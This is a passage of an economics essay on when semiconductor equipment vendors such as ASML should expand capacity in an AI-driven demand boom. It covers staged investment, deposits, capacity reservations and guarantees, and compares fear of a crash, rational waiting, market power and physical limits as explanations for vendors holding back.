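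They also looked at demand that tends to return to a normal level, as orders for chip tools often have. When such demand is above normal, a firm should almost ignore the current level unless demand falls back very slowly, because the boom would probably be over by the time a new factory opened. The case for building early in an AI boom therefore depends on whether the vendor is facing a lasting trend or a spike. Waiting for more firm orders is useful only if those orders help the vendor distinguish the two, and an order book can look equally full in both cases.

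### Rivals who may move first

The basic model assumes that the opportunity will still be there next year. A vendor with rivals may lose it, because a competitor could expand first and make its own product the tool of record. Pindyck accepts this as an exception to his rule, and his formula can represent the threat of competitors' expansion as a higher payout rate. Aid and colleagues summarise the research as showing that competition eliminates the value of waiting.

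That isn't true of every market. Dai, Jiang and Wang (2022), in *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage*, model two firms that would each benefit from letting the other go first. Both wait, hoping to follow, so they invest too late. Something similar could happen among vendors that share suppliers. If Lam Research persuaded a pump maker to double its output, Applied Materials might be able to buy some of the extra pumps without taking any of the risk.

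Still, for most vendors, the threat of losing customers probably outweighs the benefit of following a rival. Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron should therefore decide whether to expand faster than ASML does, if they face similar costs and forecasts.

### Building in stages

A vendor can usually expand in stages, for example by putting up the shell of a building now and deciding later whether to equip it. *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (Majd and Pindyck, 1985) studies projects of this sort, in which a firm spends gradually and can pause if prospects get worse.

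Suppose an expansion costs €300 million, with €60 million for the shell and €240 million for equipment and training. It will be worth €600 million if demand is strong and it opens on time, €450 million if demand is strong and it opens a year late, and €100 million if demand is weak. Strong and weak demand are equally likely, and the vendor will know which it faces in a year. The shell takes so long to build that the vendor can start it now and wait a year to commit to the equipment and training without delaying the opening.

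| Plan | Gain if demand is strong | Gain if demand is weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything now | €300m | −€200m | €50m |
| Wait a year, then decide | €150m | €0m | €75m |
| Build the shell now, then decide | €300m | −€60m | €120m |

The vendor's best option is to start with the shell, followed by waiting, then building everything now. Starting with the shell costs €60 million if demand is weak and saves a year if demand is strong. The vendor would need a 57% chance of strong demand to justify building everything now instead of waiting, but only a 29% chance to justify building the shell, so a board that doesn't believe the forecast can still have good reason to build the shell.

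The stages should start with whatever takes longest, if it is fairly cheap or keeps its value. Buildings often qualify, but test equipment for one model usually doesn't. The space in ASML's 2022 plan worked much like a building shell. It cost little to leave idle and was ready when AI demand arrived.

Building a shell early saves no time if something else takes longer. A vendor facing 40-month waits for some components may do better to order those first, especially if it can use them in several models or cancel the order up to an agreed date. ASML may do better to help Zeiss expand first, since it can't use new halls without lenses. A cancellable order moves some of the risk to the supplier, which then has to decide whether to expand or wait for a firmer commitment.

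A vendor can also learn things by starting small that it wouldn't learn by waiting. Crouzet and Eberly (2026), in *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, argue that uncertainty delays spending on buildings and equipment because the relevant news arrives whether or not a firm invests. But uncertainty can speed up research, because a company learns whether a drug works only by running the trial. Expanding chip-tool output involves both kinds of uncertainty. ASML will get news about AI demand even if it does nothing, but it can't be sure how quickly its suppliers can train people and raise output until it asks them to try.

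Building in small stages adds cost, because a vendor pays for planning, permits and construction crews each time. In the utility model of Bar-Ilan and colleagues, each new plant has a fixed cost of $100 million, so the utility builds in large steps. When demand growth doubles, the best plant size rises from about 1,090 to 1,550 megawatts, and the utility builds a plant every 2.2 years instead of every 3.1. A vendor in a takeoff-scale surge should likewise make each stage larger and start the next one sooner. If demand is doubling every year and each stage takes two years, the vendor will have to start the second stage before seeing how customers respond to the first.

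## Choosing the guarantees that would justify building early

A vendor takes a large risk, mostly for its customers' benefit, when it has to start a second expansion before seeing how customers respond to the first. Customers can take on some of that risk by agreeing to pay for the tools even if they no longer want them.

Chip-tool makers have good reason to hesitate before expanding capacity, because a vendor collects only part of what an extra tool is worth. Taylor and Plambeck (2007), in *Simple Relational Contracts to Motivate Capacity Investment*, model a supplier that has to build capacity before it can agree a price with its customer. Suppose each tool earns the two companies €100 million between them, and the capacity to build it costs €40 million. Together they would do best with enough capacity to meet the 60th percentile of demand. But if the supplier expects to get only half of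 the €100 million when they bargain, it will build only enough for the 20th percentile, an underinvestment that economists call a hold-up problem.

### What each signal costs the sender

A signal of future demand is worth roughly what the sender would lose if the demand didn't appear. The table lists signals from the cheapest to the most expensive for the sender, though the order near the bottom depends on the sums involved. In a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for the tools whether or not it takes them.

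| Signal | What the sender loses if it is wrong | Who bears a crash | What the vendor can enforce | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public spending plan | Some credibility with investors | Vendor | Nothing | The company cuts the plan, or spends the money on buildings and power |
| Soft order | Some of the vendor's trust | Vendor | Nothing | The customer cancels |
| Firm order | Any cancellation charge | Mostly the vendor | The charge in the contract | The customer keeps postponing delivery |
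| Down payment | The deposit | Both | Keeping money it already has | The customer asks to move the deposit to a later order |
| Paid capacity reservation | The fee | Both | Keeping the fee | The fee is too small, or the vendor doesn't build |
| Take-or-pay contract | Up to the full price | Customer, while it is solvent | Payment, in court if necessary | Default or renegotiation |
| Third party's promise to buy | Up to the full price | Third party | Payment, if the vendor meets the conditions | The same crash ruins the third party, or it disputes the conditions |

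A chipmaker that cancels a soft order risks losing some of the vendor's trust, and Taylor and Plambeck point out that it can keep that trust by paying compensation. But the chipmaker will keep a promise only if doing so costs no more than the trust is worth. Suppose the trust is worth €20 million a year to the chipmaker, or about €200 million in total at a 10% discount rate. If each machine it no longer needs would cost it €50 million after resale, it will keep its word on up to four machines. It would break a promise to take 40, and a sensible vendor knows that in advance.

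While a vendor is still developing a new model, the vendor and its customer can't specify the machine well enough to write an enforceable contract, so the customer can offer only an informal promise. Taylor and Plambeck find that the customer should promise to buy a set quantity if production is cheap and either capacity is also cheap or the companies care a lot about future business. Otherwise, it should promise only a price per unit.

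A forecast-commitment contract is also possible, and falls between a soft order and a firm one. *Supplier Commitment and Production Decisions Under a Forecast-Commitment Contract* (Durango-Cohen and Yano, 2006) studies an arrangement in which the customer's minimum order depends on its own forecast and on how much the supplier commits to provide. If a chipmaker had to buy at least 80% of any forecast the vendor accepted, forecasting 20 tools when it needed 10 would oblige it to buy 16. That should discourage inflated forecasts without requiring anyone to put up cash.

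A vendor may not want to enforce firm orders and take-or-pay contracts, even though they look much stronger on paper. If one of ASML's two largest customers owed it €2 billion for unwanted machines and asked to pay two years later, ASML would have to decide whether going to court was worth risking decades of future business. At the 14.2% discount rate used earlier, the delay would cost ASML about €470 million even if the customer eventually paid in full.

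A commitment further down the supply chain protects the vendor even less. ASML (2026) reported in April that long-term commitments from chipmakers' own customers supported much of the demand for its machines. Those commitments make chipmakers less likely to cancel orders, but ASML isn't a party to them. If Nvidia paid TSMC for chips it no longer wanted, TSMC could keep the money and still cancel its tool orders.

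### How a contract makes a forecast believable

*Contracting to Assure Supply* (Cachon and Lariviere, 2001) studies a customer that knows more about its future demand than its only supplier does. The customer offers a forecast along with a contract, the supplier builds capacity, and the customer places its final order once it has better information. Since the customer has every reason to exaggerate its forecast, the supplier should judge demand by whether the contract includes terms that only a customer with strong demand would offer.

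A one-off payment can convince the supplier, but it's expensive because it costs every customer the same, whatever demand they expect. A minimum purchase commitment is better. A chipmaker that expects to need 120 to 160 tools loses nothing by promising to buy at least 100, while one that expects to need 60 to 100 might have to buy 40 it can't use. The commitment is useful because the supplier doesn't know the odds of high demand. If both companies knew them, it would be wasteful, since it could force the supplier to build tools nobody wanted.

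*Strategic Commitments for an Optimal Capacity Decision Under Asymmetric Forecast Information* (Özer and Wei, 2006) develops two contracts of this kind. In an advance purchase, the customer places a firm order before the supplier builds, which lets the customer prove that its forecast is honest. In a capacity reservation, the supplier sets fees for different amounts of capacity and learns about demand from the amount the customer chooses.

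*Capacity Reservation and Wholesale Price Contracts under Forecast Sharing* (Schiffels and Voigt, 2021) gives a worked example of a reservation. A supplier sells a part for 75 and pays 60 for each unit of capacity. The buyer resells the part for 100. Demand is equally likely to be low (anywhere from 0 to 200 units) or high (200 to 400), and only the buyer knows which. A supplier that ignores the buyer's forecast builds 80 units of capacity. The two companies then earn a combined 2,400 on average, 43% of the 5,600 they could earn if they shared information and acted as one.

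Now suppose the supplier will build only what the buyer reserves. It offers 64 units for a fee of 1,344, or 280 units for 6,344. The buyer still pays 75 for each unit it takes.

| Buyer's expected profit | Reserves 64 units | Reserves 280 units |
|---|---|---|
| Demand is low | 0 | −3,844 |
| Demand is high | 256 | 256 |

A buyer with low demand would lose heavily by exaggerating, so it reserves 64. A buyer with high demand does equally well either way, and a very small discount would persuade it to reserve 280. The companies' combined profit rises to 5,568, which is 99.4% of the maximum.

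These fees cut the buyer's average profit from 1,800 to 128 and raise the supplier's from 600 to 5,440. But the supplier could charge less and still tell the two kinds of buyer apart, since with these capacities any gap between the two fees from 1,156 to 5,000 is enough. If it charged nothing for 64 units and 3,000 for 280, the buyer would make 2,472 on average and the supplier 3,096, so both would do better than without reservations. That seems a more sensible model for ASML, which will need the same customers for its next generation of machines.

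Reservations matter much less when the supplier has a high margin. If capacity costs 15 a unit instead of 60, a supplier that ignores the forecast builds 320 units, and the companies already earn 92% of the maximum. Reservations raise this to 99%. Özer and Wei likewise conclude that the best contract depends on margins and on how much more the customer knows. ASML's margins are high compared with the cost of a slot, so paid reservations are probably more useful to its low-margin parts suppliers than to ASML itself.

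Schiffels and Voigt also tested the example on 234 participants, mainly students. At a fixed price with no reservations, about a third of the forecasts of high demand were false. With reservations, about 88% of forecasts were true. Buyers who had low demand but claimed it was high never chose the largest reservation, so their reservations were a better guide to their demand than their forecasts. Suppliers earned more with reservations and buyers earned less. The gains were smaller than theory predicts, partly because suppliers chose poor capacity levels, and reservations had no advantage when buyers were already honest. Professional buyers negotiating over billions may behave differently, but I expect them to be at least as skilled at exaggerating demand as students are.

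### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose a slot costs a vendor F and a completed sale earns it M before that cost. If the customer cancels, with probability q, the vendor keeps a deposit of d. Its expected profit from building the slot is:

(1 − q)M + qd − F

The smallest deposit that lets it break even is therefore:

d = (F − (1 − q)M) / q

If F is €40 million, M is €50 million and q is 50%, the vendor expects €25 million from the sale and needs another €15 million. It collects the deposit only half the time, so d has to be €30 million.

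These figures are close to the earlier estimates for an EUV system whose buyer would otherwise wait a year. An idle slot cost €42 million and the delay cost ASML €13 million, so M is about €55 million. A €30 million deposit would be 15% of the price of a €200 million machine.

| Chance of cancellation (q) | Deposit needed (d) |
|---|---|
| 20% or less | None |
| 30% | €17m |
| 40% | €25m |
| 50% | €30m |
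| 70% | €36m |
| 90% | €39m |

As the cancellation rate rises, the required deposit increases quickly at first, then levels off just below the €40 million cost of the slot. A vendor that can't tell whether its customers will cancel 50% or 70% of their orders needs to ask for only €6 million more to be safe. A vendor that assumes 20% when the true figure is 40% will ask for no deposit and lose an average of €10 million per slot.

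Besides discouraging phantom orders, a deposit makes customers less likely to cancel real ones. A chipmaker that has paid a deposit owes less on delivery, so it will still take a tool whose value has fallen somewhat. TradingView's *Key facts* reports that ASML now asks for large deposits partly to discourage cancellations.

Suppose a €200 million machine is equally likely to be worth anything from €100 million to €300 million to the chipmaker when it is delivered. With no deposit, the chipmaker cancels if the machine is worth less than €200 million, which happens half the time. With a €30 million deposit, it cancels only if the machine is worth less than €170 million, so q, the chance of cancellation, falls to 35%. Because q is lower, the vendor can manage with a smaller deposit of about €24 million, at which the chipmaker cancels 38% of the time.

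### Paying for capacity that the vendor doesn't build

Customers face a risk too, because a vendor might take their money and not expand. Cachon and Lariviere distinguish forced compliance, where the supplier has to build the capacity it has agreed to, from voluntary compliance, where it can build less. The difference matters because a customer often can't check how many skilled workers or parts a vendor has reserved for its orders.

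With the €30 million deposit, a vendor that builds the slot breaks even on average. A vendor that doesn't build earns €15 million on average, because it refunds the deposit if the customer still wants the tool and keeps it if the customer cancels. A deposit can make a vendor willing to sign a contract, but even a larger one wouldn't make it more willing to build, because the vendor keeps the deposit after a cancellation whether or not it has built anything.

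The customer needs a term that depends on delivery. If the vendor had to pay €30 million for failing to deliver, on top of refunding the deposit, it would do as well by building as by not building. The customer could achieve the same result by paying €30 million more for each tool delivered, and the vendor would then need no deposit. In Cachon and Lariviere's model, too, a customer that can't force its supplier to comply has to rely on what it pays for its final order.

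Few vendors would cheat a major customer this openly. A vendor is more likely to take reservations for 100 tools, prepare to build 80, and hope that enough customers cancel. Customers can make this harder by paying in stages, as the vendor finishes a cleanroom or takes delivery of the lenses. A shortfall in EUV systems is also easier to notice, because each one is enormous and a chipmaker can count the systems it receives.

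### When every customer cancels at once

The deposit formula, like the average conversion rate, can mislead a vendor whose customers all depend on the same boom. Suppose a vendor builds 100 slots with the costs above.

| | Vendor's profit with €30m deposits | With €40m deposits |
|---|---|---|
| No customer cancels | €1bn | €1bn |
| Customers cancel half the orders | €0 | €0.5bn |
| Customers cancel every order | −€1bn | €0 |

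If each order has an independent 50% chance of cancellation, a vendor that holds a €30 million deposit on each one will nearly always finish within €200 million of breaking even. If all the orders depend on AI spending, the vendor might instead face an even chance of gaining or losing €1 billion. Only a deposit of €40 million, the full cost of a slot, protects it from that loss.

Even that may not be enough. In normal times, a vendor can often keep the deposit on a cancelled tool and sell the tool to the next customer in the queue. After a crash, no customers are waiting, and the vendor also has a hall's worth of production slots for the following year with no orders or deposits.

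A guarantee is worth less if the customer might default. A vendor that already has the deposit in cash is fairly safe if the customer goes bankrupt, but one that expects further instalments may never receive them. Adding guarantors helps only if they are unlikely to fail together. If a chipmaker and an AI developer each have a 20% chance of being unable to pay, and those risks are independent, there is a 4% chance that neither can pay. If both depend on AI revenue, that chance could be close to 20%.

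### Getting the guarantee to the parts suppliers

A deposit paid to ASML helps its pump supplier only if ASML passes some of it on. For the parts supplier in the earlier example, F is €200,000 and M is €300,000, so with a 50% chance of cancellation it needs a guarantee of €100,000 per part. ASML's advance payments and loans to Zeiss show that a vendor can support a crucial supplier directly, but ASML has about 900 suppliers.

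Each supplier also depends on the others. If ten suppliers of essential parts each have a 95% chance of expanding on time, there is only about a 60% chance that all ten will. A supplier that expands on time could therefore end up with capacity it can't use because another supplier was late. A guarantee for the parts should pay a supplier that is ready on time even if a shortage elsewhere holds up the machine. Otherwise, suppliers may all expand only as fast as the most cautious one.

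### What a guarantee for a takeoff-scale surge would need

A customer's guarantee only has to last long enough to repay ASML's investment at a price the customer will accept, even though the buildings can last 45 years. The earlier estimate was about €63 million in halls and equipment for each extra EUV slot. The table shows the yearly payment that would recover this at a 14.2% return, on the cautious assumption that the slot is worth nothing once the guarantee ends.

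| Years of guaranteed payments | Payment per slot each year |
|---|---|
| 1 | €72m |
| 2 | €38m |
| 3 | €27m |
| 5 | €18m |
| 10 | €12m |

Extending the payments from one year to three cuts the yearly amount by more than 60%, while extending them from five to ten cuts it by only a third. Three to five years therefore looks like a reasonable target. The payments don't cover wages or parts, so a vendor that kept its staff through a slump would need more.

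A guarantee's term should start when the new capacity opens, which may be long after the customer signs. TradingView reports that the first phase of ASML's Eindhoven expansion will come into use in 2029, so the customers that Shilov described as eager to order into 2030 would fill it for two years at most. If the capacity takes two years to build, a guarantee that covers three to five years of output has to last five to seven years from signing.

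The guarantee's size depends on what it covers. ASML plans to have capacity for about 110 EUV systems a year by 2028, so doubling that would take capacity for about another 110 a year. The rough costs below use the same method as the earlier estimates and also apply it to the €2 billion that ASML expected its suppliers to invest.

| Cost of doubling EUV capacity from 110 to 220 a year | Estimate |
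|---|---|
| ASML's halls and equipment | €6.9bn |
| Suppliers' investment | €5.5bn |
| Staff and parts for one idle year | €3.1bn |
| Total | €15.5bn |

A guarantee of about €15.5 billion on the slots would cover nearly all of the vendor's loss if demand disappeared just as the new capacity opened. A promise to buy the extra 110 machines every year for three years would cost €66 billion at €200 million each, and in that case would leave the buyer with 330 unneeded machines. Guaranteeing the slots is much cheaper, at least if the aim is only to get the vendor to build.

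The next doubling would need 220 more slots and cost about €31 billion, more than twice the cash and short-term investments ASML held at the end of 2025. ASML might barely be able to risk the first doubling alone, but risking the second would be reckless. These estimates could easily be too low, since they rely on 2022 prices and a rush to build would push up wages and construction costs. They also cover only EUV systems, and chipmakers would need more etching, deposition and inspection tools as well, or the extra EUV systems would sit mostly idle.

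The hardest part may be finding a guarantor that could pay. AI developers have the most to gain from extra tools, but the guarantee would fall due after an AI crash, when they would be least able to pay. If a developer has only a 20% chance of being able to pay after a crash, its €15.5 billion promise would then be worth about €3 billion to the vendor. A cloud company with large profits from other businesses would be a better guarantor. A chipmaker would fall in between, depending on how much of its revenue comes from AI.

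A government's solvency depends much less on AI than an AI developer's does, but a later government may not want to honour the promise, particularly if the factories are abroad. A contract that commits the money at the start would be more convincing than one that relies on a new budget every year. Neither a government nor an AI developer has much use for an EUV system itself, so whichever gives the guarantee should promise to pay for unused production slots, or have a chipmaker ready to run any machines it buys.

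An AI developer could also put the money in escrow, an account held by an independent bank. The bank would pay the vendor if orders fell below an agreed level and return the money to the developer if they didn't. The developer would have to set the cash aside during the boom, when it has many other uses for it, but the vendor's protection would then hardly depend on the developer staying solvent. Customers have put large sums into a vendor before. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy 23% of ASML for €3.85 billion, according to ASML's announcement. They also agreed to contribute €1.38 billion to its research, according to a later ASML statement, though the programme was meant to speed up new technology rather than add capacity.

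The guarantor should leave the vendor with a small share of any loss. A fully protected vendor has no reason to stop building when its customers start to hesitate, and it usually learns of their hesitation before the guarantor does. The guarantor can also commit in stages, as a vendor can. In the earlier example, covering only the shell at first would put at most €60 million at risk instead of €200 million.

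## Testing the reasons for restraint: ASML and its rivals in the AI boom

ASML already has several protections that should make a vendor willing to build early. By October 2026 it was taking large deposits, and since the summer it had held orders for nearly all the standard EUV systems it planned to build in 2027. Its customers had long-term agreements with their own customers. Even so, it expected to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. Its decisions over the previous year can help show whether fear of a crash, rational waiting, market power or physical limits best explains why vendors hold back.

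### From a flat forecast to a shortage

In October 2025, ASML (2025) expected only that its 2026 sales would be no lower than in 2025. It had booked €5.4 billion of orders in the latest quarter against €7.5 billion of sales, a book-to-bill ratio of about 0.72. Even allowing for the service work included in sales, ASML did not appear to be about to run short of capacity.

In its results video for the third quarter of 2025, ASML (2025) told investors that new commitments to AI had eased some uncertainty about demand, but that Chinese customers would probably buy much less in 2026. Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), a Chinese-language record of the results call, summarises management's view that AI investment takes time to turn into orders and would only partly affect 2026.

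Chipmakers were cautious too. In November 2025, *The semiconductor industry is showing restraint amid AI boom* (Van Gerven, 2025) reported that they were raising their capital spending only modestly, and attributed this to their experience of past booms and busts. Nvidia had $500 billion in orders, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, went to a TSMC sports event to ask for more wafers. TSMC agreed to supply more, but not as many as he wanted. The bank UBS expected worldwide spending on AI infrastructure to rise from $423 billion in 2025 to $572 billion in 2026, so TSMC's caution was not due to a lack of customers. Because of that caution, some of the AI demand never reached ASML as orders.

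That changed within weeks. ASML received €13.2 billion of orders in the last quarter of 2025, nearly double the €6.85 billion analysts had expected, according to Bloomberg's *ASML Investors Press Executives on Outlook Despite Bookings Beat* (2026). Analysts immediately began to question whether ASML could expand fast enough, and the company has raised its plans repeatedly since.

| Date of plan | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
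|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sales no lower than in 2025 | – | – |
| April 2026 | Sales of €36–40bn; at least 60 standard EUV systems | At least 80 standard EUV systems | – |
| July 2026 | Sales of €43–45bn; about 65 systems | About 85 systems | About 110 systems, still under investigation |
| October 2026 | Sales of €44–45bn | Planned output will not meet demand | 110 systems will not meet demand; perhaps a dozen more |

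Under the April plan, ASML could build at least 80 systems in 2027 if customer demand supported it, finance chief Roger Dassen said in an interview published by the company (ASML, 2026). The 60 systems planned for 2026 are about 36% more than the 44 standard systems ASML sold in 2025. RTÉ reported an increase of 25%, but it seems to have compared the 60 with all 48 EUV systems sold in 2025, including four High-NA machines.

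ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, promised shareholders that month that the company would avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck "by all possible means". KSL's *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*, a Reuters article from October, compares that promise with what happened next.

In July ASML (2026) announced that it would add 30% to its EUV capacity in 2027 and was investigating another 30% for 2028. It had the same plans for immersion machines, the most advanced DUV systems, which project the pattern through a film of water. It also raised the midpoint of its 2026 sales forecast by €6 billion. Building 65 EUV systems instead of 60 would account for only about €1.2 billion of that, so most of the increase must have come from other machines, upgrades and service. ASML could sell more within the year, but it could add very few EUV systems.

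Three months later, customers had raised their forecasts again. According to Xinhua, Fouquet said that planned supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028, and that ASML was looking for ways to add capacity, "especially in 2028 and beyond". KSL reports that ASML might add about a dozen EUV systems to the 110 it had planned for 2028. Dassen described the deposits ASML now requires as "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels. ASML was also declining orders for 2029 and 2030 for the time being.

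ASML's caution had already slowed its production of immersion machines. During 2025 it expected demand for them to fall significantly, so production started slowly in 2026. Demand then recovered, and ASML and its suppliers had to speed up again, which took months. ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026, roughly as many as in 2025, even though memory makers were desperate to expand.

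### How far the industry's forecasts moved

Like ASML, SEMI underestimated demand. In December 2025 it forecast that chipmakers would buy $135.2 billion of wafer fab equipment in 2027. By July 2026 it had raised the forecast to about $175 billion, 30% more. The table breaks down the revision by type of chip. DRAM is the working memory in computers, including the fast stacks beside AI processors, while NAND is used for storage.

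| Equipment sales expected in 2027 | December 2025 forecast | July 2026 forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry and logic | $75.2bn | $92.1bn | +22% |
| DRAM | $27.9bn | $49.4bn | +77% |
| NAND | $16.9bn | $18.2bn | +8% |
| All wafer fab equipment | $135.2bn | $175.3bn | +30% |

DRAM tools account for more than half of the $40 billion increase. Similarly, Fouquet said in July's results video that ASML expected its sales to memory makers to grow 75% in 2026, compared with about 25% for advanced foundry and logic customers (ASML, 2026). A vendor that judged the AI boom mainly by TSMC's orders would have missed most of the increase.

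SEMI bases its forecasts partly on what the largest vendors tell it, so the July figure presumably reflects what vendors expected to be able to ship as well as what customers wanted. If so, demand may have risen by more than 30%. SEMI expected growth to slow to 14% in 2028, which would take sales to $200 billion. Both that forecast and ASML's planned 30% are far below a takeoff-scale surge.

### Vendors with competitors

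Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA should in theory be quicker to expand than ASML, because most of their customers could buy from a competitor instead. Industry totals provide a rough check. SEMI's July forecast has wafer fab equipment sales growing by 23% in 2026. ASML's guidance implies that its machine sales will grow by about 34% from €24.5 billion in 2025, a figure that excludes its service and upgrade business. At a constant exchange rate, sales by all other toolmakers combined would then grow by roughly 20%.

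The gap looks likely to continue. SEMI expects total sales to grow by 22% in 2027, while ASML plans to build 30% more EUV and immersion machines. If the four other large vendors were planning to expand much faster than ASML, their input should have raised SEMI's forecast.

This is fairly weak evidence that competition doesn't make vendors bolder. Sales depend on customer demand as well as on how much vendors are willing to build, and Fouquet reports that chipmakers are using more lithography on each new generation of chips. That would make ASML grow faster than Applied or Lam even if all three were equally willing to expand. An industry total also can't show whether one of the four vendors has committed to far more capacity than the others.

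Long waits seem to extend beyond ASML. The 40-month component waits reported in 2026 affected equipment makers in general, and delivery times for some tools had as much as doubled by July. If market power were the main cause of shortages, vendors with strong competitors should have much shorter queues.

Outside EUV, ASML competes with companies such as Nikon and KLA. In July Fouquet said ASML was winning customers for its "dry" DUV machines, which work without a film of water, and that chipmakers were adopting more of its inspection equipment. KLA's customers evidently have an alternative for at least some instruments, which gives KLA a reason to deliver on time.

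ASML expects EUV sales to grow by more than 45% in 2026 and sales of its other machines by about 25%. If it were holding back wherever customers had no alternative, EUV sales should be growing more slowly than the others. Here too, the difference may reflect what customers want, but ASML's monopoly in EUV hasn't stopped it from expanding its most profitable product line faster than the rest of its business.

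### How much restraint is there to explain?

A vendor can run short without holding back. If ASML had built exactly what its customers were asking for in late 2025, it would still have been short by October 2026, because customers kept asking for more. Much of the shortage therefore came from a forecasting error that ASML shared with its customers, SEMI and the analysts who expected half as many orders.

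But a vendor can leave room for such errors. On the July results call, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Dassen described the 85 EUV systems planned for 2027 as the balance between what customers wanted and what ASML was asking of itself and its suppliers. Fouquet added that demand for 2027 was still changing. A vendor that builds only for expected demand will run short about half the time, even with good forecasts. By July, ASML's forecasts had been too low twice in a row.

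So ASML's decision to leave little or no slack is what needs explaining. The earlier estimates suggested that it should build enough capacity for about the 72nd percentile of demand if it loses every sale it can't fill. If customers wait three to five years instead, it should build for roughly median demand, which is close to what Dassen described.

The shortage may also be smaller than it looks. Fouquet's October warning relied partly on customers' forecasts, which chipmakers have an incentive to inflate when machines are scarce. If they forecast needing 150 EUV systems in 2028 but bought only three-quarters of them, ASML would need to build about 112, almost exactly what it already plans. The deposits make firm orders more believable, but they don't apply to forecasts.

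KSL reports that in July, TSMC did not expect equipment supply to constrain its expansion, which is another reason for some doubt. TSMC, ASML's largest customer, may have secured its machines early and left others short. It was also planning to expand less than Nvidia wanted, which made it less likely to run out of tools. In either case, building more EUV systems would not necessarily have given Nvidia many more processors in 2026.

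TSMC made that statement when ASML also believed it could meet demand, so the statement doesn't contradict the October warning. On 15 October TSMC kept its 2026 spending plan at $60–64 billion, but that is weak evidence about whether TSMC will have enough machines in 2028.

### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations overlap, and ASML could have more than one reason for leaving so little slack. They do lead to some different predictions.

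| Explanation | What ASML should do | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a crash | Save cash, demand deposits and take binding orders as far ahead as possible | Building before orders arrive |
| Rational waiting | Take cheap steps first and expand as it learns more | Holding back after demand is clear |
| Market power | Let queues grow, raise prices and keep future prices open | Looking hard for more capacity |
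| Physical limits | Build all it can, with little response to extra money or orders | Idle space, parts or trained staff |

### Fear of a crash

The deposits are the best evidence that ASML worries about a bust, because a company sure of its customers wouldn't need to make cancelling expensive. Investors are worried too. KSL reports that ASML's shares traded at about 30 times expected earnings in October, down from more than 45 times in June, even though analysts had raised their earnings estimates. Janardan Menon of the investment bank Jefferies attributed the drop mainly to scepticism about very high expectations for 2028 and 2029. On the day the article appeared, the cost of insuring against defaults by US technology companies reached a record.

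ASML's other decisions are harder to explain by fear of a repeat of 2001, since a company with that fear would presumably hold on to its cash. ASML's cash and short-term investments fell from €13.3 billion at the end of 2025 to €7.6 billion at the end of June. Some of that may have gone into preparing for higher output, but ASML also bought back about €1.1 billion of its shares in the second quarter alone. At the earlier estimate of €63 million a slot, the buyback money would have paid for the halls and equipment to build about 17 more EUV systems a year.

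Fear is an even weaker explanation for ASML's refusal to take orders for 2029 and 2030, because those orders would presumably come with large deposits, which are the insurance a frightened vendor should want. ASML also started building a campus in Eindhoven before accepting any orders for 2029, when the first phase will open, although the building may be a fairly cheap first step.

Shareholders haven't clearly pushed ASML towards caution either. In January analysts worried mainly that it had too little capacity, and in October they worried that demand might not last. An executive could cite these concerns to justify either expanding or holding back.

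Fear explains other companies' restraint better than it explains ASML's. Van Gerven attributes chipmakers' modest spending in 2025 to fear, and ASML's suppliers had lost money that year preparing for orders that didn't come. ASML could therefore have ended up with too little capacity because other companies were afraid, even if it was not very afraid itself.

### Rational waiting

ASML has expanded largely as the theory of waiting predicts. It began by getting more machines out of its existing cleanrooms, which is cheap compared with building new ones. It planned 30% more capacity for 2027 but only "investigated" the increase for 2028, and it raised its plans as more orders arrived. It is also checking whether customers will be ready to use machines in 2029 and 2030 before it sells them any.

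When an analyst asked in July whether ASML was waiting for orders, Dassen replied, "we're not waiting, we're preempting", because ASML was preparing to build 110 EUV systems in 2028 without having orders for all of them. This deserves some credit, but investigating an expansion costs little, and Dassen was speaking to analysts who had doubted ASML's capacity plans for months.

The timing supports Dassen more than the quote does. Fouquet said in July that ASML had been working hard to raise output for six to nine months, which means it started between October 2025 and January 2026, around the time the large orders were coming in and possibly before. ASML reported record orders in January, and less than three months later it announced a plan for 80 systems in 2027. Even counting from the start of the quarter in which those orders arrived, the decision took only about six months.

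Waiting does help explain why ASML didn't expand sooner. In mid-2025 it couldn't confirm that it would grow at all in 2026, and its orders that autumn gave it little reason to change that outlook. Given what it knew then, hiring and training people to build 100 EUV systems a year would have been a big gamble, since it was on course to sell fewer than 50.

Waiting for clearer demand is a less convincing reason for ASML's July plan. By then the company had orders for nearly all its 2027 EUV capacity and many for 2028, and its customers were describing their own demand years ahead. If uncertainty had been the main obstacle, ASML would probably have added some spare capacity for 2027 at that point. Instead, it raised its target only slightly, from the 80 machines announced in April to about 85.

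### Market power

ASML is benefiting from the shortage. It expects to gain from price increases in 2027 and 2028, and Dassen told analysts in July that current conditions gave it more freedom on pricing than in the past. Higher prices would take time to appear in sales because customers order so far ahead. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported a gross margin of 57.5% for the third quarter, above the 51–53% that ASML had expected in April for the full year.

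Higher margins don't prove that ASML is restricting supply. Dassen attributed ASML's improved 2026 margin to profitable upgrades, a better mix of machines and higher output, which spreads fixed costs over more sales. Higher output would reduce the shortage. Some of the price increases will also reflect better machines. ASML's next standard EUV model should process 260 wafers an hour, compared with 230 for the current one, so a chipmaker could pay 10% more for it and still pay slightly less per wafer.

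The queue for ASML's machines doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the market-power argument. If a monopolist charged as much as customers would bear, it would have no queue, because everyone still willing to pay could get a machine. Customers are competing for ASML's machines at the current price, so ASML must be charging less than it could, probably to protect its relationships with them.

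The argument can't be dismissed, though, because the price effect wouldn't need to be large. If ASML didn't build the extra dozen EUV systems in 2028, it would lose about €1.3 billion in gross profit, at the earlier estimate of €107 million each. It could make up that loss by raising the average price of the other 110 by about €12 million, or 5%. A vendor might easily get a 5% increase in a severe shortage. Yet ASML is trying to build the dozen, even though by this calculation it could earn at least as much gross profit without them.

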